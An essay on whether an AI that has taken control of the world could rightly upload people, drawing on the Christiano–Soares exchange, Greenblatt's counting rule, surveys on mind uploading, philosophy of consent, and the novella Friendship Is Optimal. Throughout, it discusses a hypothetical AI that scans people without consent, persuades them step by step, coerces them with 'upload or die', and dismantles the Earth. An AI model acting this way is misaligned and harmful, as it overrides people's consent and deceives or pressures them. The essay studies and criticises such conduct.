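Christiano thinks ordinary kindness includes asking those it is meant to help. In his 2023 exchange with Soares, he imagined a weaker species that can talk, waiting for humans who have no reason to harm it. One creature thinks the humans may leave them a trillionth of the universe and let them get on with their lives. Another is sure the humans will have strong opinions about how the creatures should live and impose changes as bad as murder. Christiano's view is closer to the first creature's. He thinks people who try to respect someone's preferences usually respect their independence too.

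Soares worried that creatures might agree, step by step, to something they would have rejected at the start. He also asked which wishes an AI should go by, since what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want and what they would want after long thought can all differ. If an AI simply granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would use theirs in ways that left them alive and well. The AI would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's wishes includes letting the baby grow up.

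Soares doubted that even humans could do right by very alien creatures without working out what those creatures would want if they were wiser. Christiano answered that nobody needs to work that out to avoid killing everyone. Another participant suggested that doing right by someone just means whatever that person would take it to mean. On that view, an AI could defer to Ana about both her wishes and how to work them out.

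Christiano is more convincing about the scan, because the AI can ask Ana a single question, "May I destroy your brain and run a copy of it?", and she can say no even if her preferences are muddled. Soares's worry about small steps fits gradual replacement better. Suppose the AI offers Ana a small implant because she has started to forget names. A year later it offers to replace a failing part of her brain, and then the part next to it. She agrees every time, and after ten years she has no biological brain left, although she would have refused a scan on the first day. The AI could prevent this by telling her at the start where the steps were likely to lead. A superintelligent AI would usually know, so if it asked her only about the next step, it would be hiding the likely outcome from her.

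### Greenblatt's rule

Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person didn't consent and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection. A footnote to the Redwood Research notes extends this to people who would object only because they strongly disliked what happened to them afterwards. He also counts it as a death if the AI alters someone without their informed consent and the change either seems to them as bad as dying or turns them into an extremely different person. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they highly approve of the AI.

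So the rule is stricter about drastic alterations than about uploads. Even if the AI never asked Ana, her upload can be left out of the count because she would have been fine with it on reflection, but a drastic alteration needs her informed consent.

Greenblatt's rule would be too permissive as a rule about what an AI may do. Suppose Ana says no today, but the AI predicts that she would say yes after ten years of reading philosophy. The AI could scan her tonight and Greenblatt wouldn't count a death. Or suppose she says yes because the AI is very persuasive, though she would be appalled if she thought about it for longer. He wouldn't count that upload as a death either, unless he means that the consent must be informed. Since either yes is enough, the AI can rely on whichever is easier to get. Greenblatt wrote the rule for a forecast, where it works well enough, but an AI seeking permission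 should need both Ana's actual consent and the consent she would give on reflection.

### What people say about uploading

No survey seems to have asked people whether they would accept an upload from an AI that had taken over the world. Some have asked whether uploading would be good for humanity. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults, chosen to match the census. They asked whether respondents supported using future technology for mind uploading, and in another question they first gave arguments on both sides, such as that uploads could live free from disease, or that they would no longer be truly human. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 59% opposed uploading. But someone could oppose uploading in general and still choose it to save their own life.

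For *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024), Thornton, Lang and colleagues recruited 128 people online and showed them a website that told the stories of two uploaded men, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. The website took about 71 minutes to go through. When asked whether they would upload if their own body were dying, 38% said they would. In spring 2020 Thornton had put the question to 82 people, mainly in the UK. Just over a quarter said they would upload, and almost twice as many said they would not. Thornton and colleagues think uploading has become more popular, but the samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, and the stories, which only the later group saw, may also have affected the answers.

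The participants cared a lot about the terms. Living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular form of existence. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy, though all the participants had just watched a character in *Soma* say that copies are "not us". Being there for loved ones was easily the most attractive thing about uploading, and mental abuse or torture was the biggest worry. More people wanted to extend their lives by a fixed period of their choosing than wanted to live for ever, and some feared an existence they couldn't end.

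Whoever runs the AI's simulated town could torture everyone in it. Ana is also healthy, so she has less reason to upload than someone who is dying. If 38% of people would upload from their deathbeds after an hour of stories about uploading, probably far fewer would accept the AI's offer.

In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues gave 1,007 people a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one. When they finish, his body collapses to the floor and he wakes up inside a computer. People rated the morality of his decision on a scale from 1 to 7. Approval averaged 4.58 among people who thought nothing survives death, 4.21 among those who weren't sure, and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. People who felt that their own lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less.

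These differences are modest, and people who approve of uploading may not be willing to do it themselves. Ana might think the scientist had every right to upload himself but not want to be uploaded. The story also treats his survival as settled, because it describes him waking up in the computer.

*Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, by Laakasuo and colleagues, describes four studies with 952 participants. People who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, as were science fiction fans and people who were anxious about death. Older people and those who valued moral purity condemned uploading more. The same group later suggested that believers may see uploading as a kind of suicide, but the earlier finding about people who condemned suicide makes this less likely.

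The wording of a question can change the answer a lot. Theos and the Faraday Institute's *Science & Religion* (2022) reports a large YouGov poll on living for ever. Fortune (2023) reported a survey that compared richer and poorer Americans, and *My hobby running deranged surveys* describes a series of small US polls that began in 2025.

| What people said they would want | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
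| To live for ever if scientists could engineer it | 5,153 people, in the poll from Theos and the Faraday Institute | 19% |
| To live for ever in perfect health and youth, free to change their mind | Americans, in *My hobby running deranged surveys* | 66% |
| To have their body preserved at death, then live for ever once revived | Americans, in *My hobby running deranged surveys* | 27% |
| To download their brain onto a computer and live for ever | Americans in households with over $250,000 a year, in Fortune | 41% |
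| To download their brain onto a computer and live for ever | Americans in households with under $50,000 a year, in Fortune | 19% |

The 66% of people who said yes were promised health and a way to opt out. The pollster's original question said explicitly that they could choose to die at any time, but the polling company objected. Far fewer people wanted to live for ever if they had to die first and trust somebody to revive them, and 46% were against it. Of these surveys, only the one in Fortune asked about uploading, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so.

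People's stated wishes are also a poor guide to what they do. For *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (2021), Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra recruited participants through classified advertisements that mentioned "brain freezing" and offered a chance to win a $100 gift card. Of the 1,478 people whose answers they kept, 20% were interested in having their bodies preserved after death but hadn't signed up, and 6% intended to do it. Four fifths of that 6% had taken no steps towards it. If 6% of all Americans intended to be preserved, that would be about twenty million people, but only about 3,100 living people had arranged it.

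People wanted control here too. When Gillett and colleagues asked what would make people significantly more likely to sign up, 44% chose being able to specify the conditions for their revival, while 37% chose a price as low as that of cremation.

These samples are all limited, and none of the questions quite matches the AI's offer. But in every survey that asked people about uploading themselves, most respondents did not say yes. An AI that asked everyone on Earth should expect billions of refusals. It should also expect a large minority to accept, so an AI that refused to upload anybody would also override people's wishes.

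### People nobody asked

An AI might start scanning people before everyone had said whether they consented. In August 2023 the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 US adults to judge a similar case. Catherine, a woman in her twenties, dies in a car accident, and her grieving friends consider paying a company to bring her back as a "virtual android" built from the texts, recordings and pictures she left behind.

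When nobody knew what Catherine would have wanted, 11% of readers found this socially acceptable. When her parents agreed to it, 27% did. Iwasaki then told some readers, chosen at random, that Catherine had agreed to it while she was alive, and the rest that she had disagreed. It was acceptable to 58% of those told she had agreed and 3% of those told she had disagreed. When Iwasaki asked people to put themselves in Catherine's place, 59% said they would have refused.

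Iwasaki tentatively concluded that the law should forbid such copies unless the dead person had consented. If most people would refuse, requiring consent means fewer people have to object. It also protects those who would have refused but never said so. The same argument applies to an AI that plans to scan everyone who hasn't objected. In Iwasaki's experiment, 77% found the copy unacceptable when Catherine's wishes were unknown, not far below the 89% when she had said no.

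Catherine's wishes mattered to people even though she was already dead and the android would only have imitated her. So an AI couldn't dismiss Ana's refusal by deciding that the emulation would be a mere replica and therefore not her concern.

### Consent that people never gave

If the AI asks Ana, and she understands the question and says yes, she has consented. An AI that hasn't asked might say that she would have agreed if it had. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients because they can't ask them, but Ana is awake and the AI can ask her.

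The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used an example to show that hypothetical consent doesn't bind people as a real agreement does. Suppose that on Monday he doesn't know the value of a painting he owns and would sell it for $100 if someone offered. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would hardly be fair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. The fact that someone would have agreed to something is at most evidence that it is good for them.

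Consent on reflection has a similar weakness, because Ana hasn't done the reflecting. It still has an advantage over asking her on the spot, when she might refuse because she wrongly thinks the scan would hurt, or accept because nobody has told her that philosophers disagree about whether she would survive. But people who think for a long time reach different conclusions, depending on their initial views and what they read. An AI trying to get her consent could probably find a course of reading that would lead her to agree.

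The AI would also have to find out what Ana would decide. The most accurate method might be to run an emulation of her and let it think for ten years. But a destructive scan would already do what the AI wanted permission for, and even a harmless one would lead to the creation of someone who may well object to having been created. Predicting Ana's decision from her messages would avoid both problems but be less reliable. Asking her would be quicker than either method.

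Or the AI could scan first and ask the emulation afterwards. If the emulation says it is content, that shows at most that it has a good life, not that Ana survived, since a mere replica would say the same. The AI can also get a yes by editing the emulation, or by deleting it and starting again with a nicer town. Even if the emulation is Ana and she sincerely approves, she is only forgiving the AI for scanning her without permission. She may be right to forgive it, but the AI couldn't rely on her answer when it scanned her, because she hadn't given it yet.

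### Deciding about something unimaginable

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices in the usual way, by imagining how each option would feel and comparing them. She gives the example of someone who has the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but they can't explain it to humans. The person can't imagine being a vampire, and becoming one would change what they care about, so they can't use their present tastes to guess whether they would like it.

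Ana is in much the same position. She can visit the simulated town with a headset and find out whether she likes the flat, but she won't learn from the visit what it is like to be an emulation, if it is like anything.

One reply to Paul is that people can learn from others' experience. If a thousand people like Ana have uploaded and nearly all of them are pleased, she has some reason to expect to be pleased as well. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew similarly suggests assigning a probability to each value you might place on the new life, then taking the weighted average. This works reasonably well for becoming a vampire, because the friends who recommend it used to be human.

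Relying on other people's reports works less well for uploading, because Ana can't be sure that the people recommending it are the ones who went into the scanner. She can learn from them what the town is like, but not whether she would survive. Paul thinks people can choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it is like, but Ana won't discover anything if she dies in the scanner.

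None of this makes consent impossible. People agree to have children without being able to imagine what it will be like, and few would call their consent invalid. But because Ana can't imagine the result, she would have to rely on the AI's description of it, and the AI has its own reasons for wanting her to say yes.

### Children

About two billion people are under fifteen. The youngest can't consent to anything, and few ten-year-olds could judge whether an emulation would be them. Parents normally make medical decisions for their children, but they are supposed to choose what the child needs, and a healthy child doesn't need to be uploaded. Iwasaki's readers were more cautious about children than about themselves. When they imagined being Catherine's parents, only 17% would have agreed to the android, compared with 28% for themselves.

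The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices the child could make later. A child who grows up in her own body can still upload at twenty, but if the AI uploads her at four with a destructive scan, she can't choose to go back. So the AI should not upload children until they are old enough to be asked, which means keeping somewhere for them to live for about fifteen years.

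If a rule kept children from uploading, they would need people to look after them. If most parents uploaded anyway, the rule would protect the children's bodies but harm them badly by separating them from their parents. Some parents would refuse to upload for that reason. Others might want to take their children with them, and it is hard to say that an orphanage run by the AI would be better. The AI could avoid this by letting parents wait to upload until their children could too.

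### Upload or die

An AI that is about to build over the Earth might tell Ana that she can either upload or die. If she says yes, her answer carries very little information. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the emulation would be her, and that life in the town would be worth u times as much to her as her ordinary life. If she is going to die anyway, uploading is better than nothing whenever p × u is above zero. If she could stay as she is, she should upload only when

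p × u > 1.

If p is 0.3, life in the town would have to be more than three times as good as her current life for uploading to be worthwhile. So someone who thinks uploading would probably kill her could sensibly refuse it one week and accept it the next, if by then she was dying. Thornton and colleagues asked about people whose bodies were dying, so the 38% who would upload may include many who expect it to fail.

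It also matters why Ana is about to die. If she has cancer, the AI is offering her a chance she wouldn't otherwise have. But if the AI's factories are going to kill her, the AI is like a robber who demands her money or her life. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by comparing them with the normal and expected course of events. An offer leaves people better off than that, and a threat leaves them worse off if they refuse. Ana would normally expect an ordinary week in her flat, so in the factory case she is facing a threat, and her consent doesn't excuse the AI.

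The AI might say that the factories will be built whatever she answers, so in the normal course of events she dies. That would be a fair point if the AI had no control over the factories, but it decided to build them.

Even if the AI won't change its plans, it should ask people whether they want to be scanned. Some would choose the scan, and others would rather have a last week at home than have a machine take their brain apart. Ana always wanted to die in her own bed, and if the AI asked her, she could at least do that.

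### *Friendship Is Optimal*

In the 2012 novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, by a writer who uses the name Iceman, a games company builds an AI to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The AI's goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. Its designer, Hanna, has forbidden it to upload anyone without their consent.

The AI keeps to this rule. It gets to know its players very well through the game and gives them companions who suit them perfectly. Then it invites them to emigrate to the game's world, where they wake up as ponies after it destroys their brains. The first people to go are keen. As more follow, the world outside starts to break down because the people who kept it running have left. Each year, those who remain have fewer friends and less reason to stay, and the AI can always tell them truthfully that the people who emigrated are happy. In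 the end it takes the Earth apart to make more computers. Under Greenblatt's rule, none of the uploads would count as deaths, because the people had agreed to them.

Forbidding the AI to lie wouldn't have helped much, since the truth was persuasive enough. Requiring consent on reflection wouldn't have helped either, because the ponies seem to be thriving, and many people might accept a life like theirs after thinking about it for years. Some readers find the ending attractive for the same reason.

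Hanna could have required the AI to keep everyone who refused at least as well off as they would have been if nobody had uploaded. The AI would then have had to run the bakeries and staff the hospitals, which would have removed a lot of the pressure, but it couldn't have replaced the people who had gone. If Ana's sister uploads, Ana is worse off, and nobody can forbid her sister to go. This kind of pressure could be strong. In the survey by Gillett and colleagues, 29% said they would be significantly more likely to sign up for cryopreservation if their loved ones did.

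A limit on persuasion would have done more. The AI could have described uploading once, in terms that critics of uploading had approved, then accepted people's answers and raised the subject again only if they did. People could still have changed their minds after talking to each other. Going by the surveys, many would have refused, and enough people might have stayed in the world outside to keep it going.

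But a superintelligent AI that wanted more ponies would also look for ways around this rule. It could make the game so lovely that players asked to stay, or get a friend to bring the subject up. Hanna's deeper mistake was to give the AI a preference about the answer, because consent rules are most useful when the AI doesn't much mind being refused. If it had cared only that people got what they wanted, and not about ponies, it would have had no reason to keep trying to change the minds of people who said no.

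### What refusals would cost

An AI that would save only a billionth of its resources by uploading people has little reason to mind if they all refuse. It might mind more if only a few refused, because it could give up far more for each of them. Nearly all it loses by sparing people is time, and keeping the Earth livable for a thousand people delays its industry about as long as keeping it livable for eight billion.

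Suppose the AI would give up a millionth of its resources to keep all eight billion people alive. If it cares about each of them equally, each person is worth about 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its resources to it. Suppose also that it loses a billionth of its resources for each year of delay, and that it places no value on uploading someone who refused. The number of refusers needed to justify a delay is then the share of resources lost to the delay divided by the share each person is worth.

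| Extra delay from sparing the refusers | Share of resources given up | Refusers needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 10⁻⁹ | 8 million |
| A month | 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 670,000 |
| A day | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | About 22,000 |
| An hour | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | About 900 |

If the AI asked everyone before trying to persuade them, billions would probably refuse, far more than it would take to justify even a year's delay. They would be in danger only if the AI then persuaded most of them. Each person who gives in leaves the AI with less reason to wait for the rest, so continuing to refuse could be fatal if the AI were as persuasive as the one in *Friendship Is Optimal*.

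Refusals would delay the AI much less if it could move people into shelters. It could scan the people who agreed while it moved the others. If moving a person took about as long as scanning them, each refusal would require one more place in a shelter but one fewer scan, and the total delay might hardly change. A shelter for the last thousand people would be tiny, and the AI could probably have it ready before the scanning was finished. The AI could also ask people in advance, while its industry was still growing and nobody was in its way, so they could have months to think without delaying it.

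An AI that treated refusal as a boundary, as Nesov hopes, wouldn't do this calculation, and one refuser would be enough. But an AI that does the calculation has to keep the delay per refuser very short, and a shelter is the obvious way to do that.

Ana might refuse the shelter as well. She wanted to die in her own bed, in a street with buses, and even if the AI brought her bed to the shelter, she wouldn't have the street. To give her what she wanted, it would have to leave at least her city, the air and the weather untouched. On these figures it wouldn't do that just for her, but it might for the millions of people who would say the same. If she had to settle for a shelter, she would have lost her home, but she could still change her mind about uploading when she was ninety, whereas she couldn't reverse a destructive scan.
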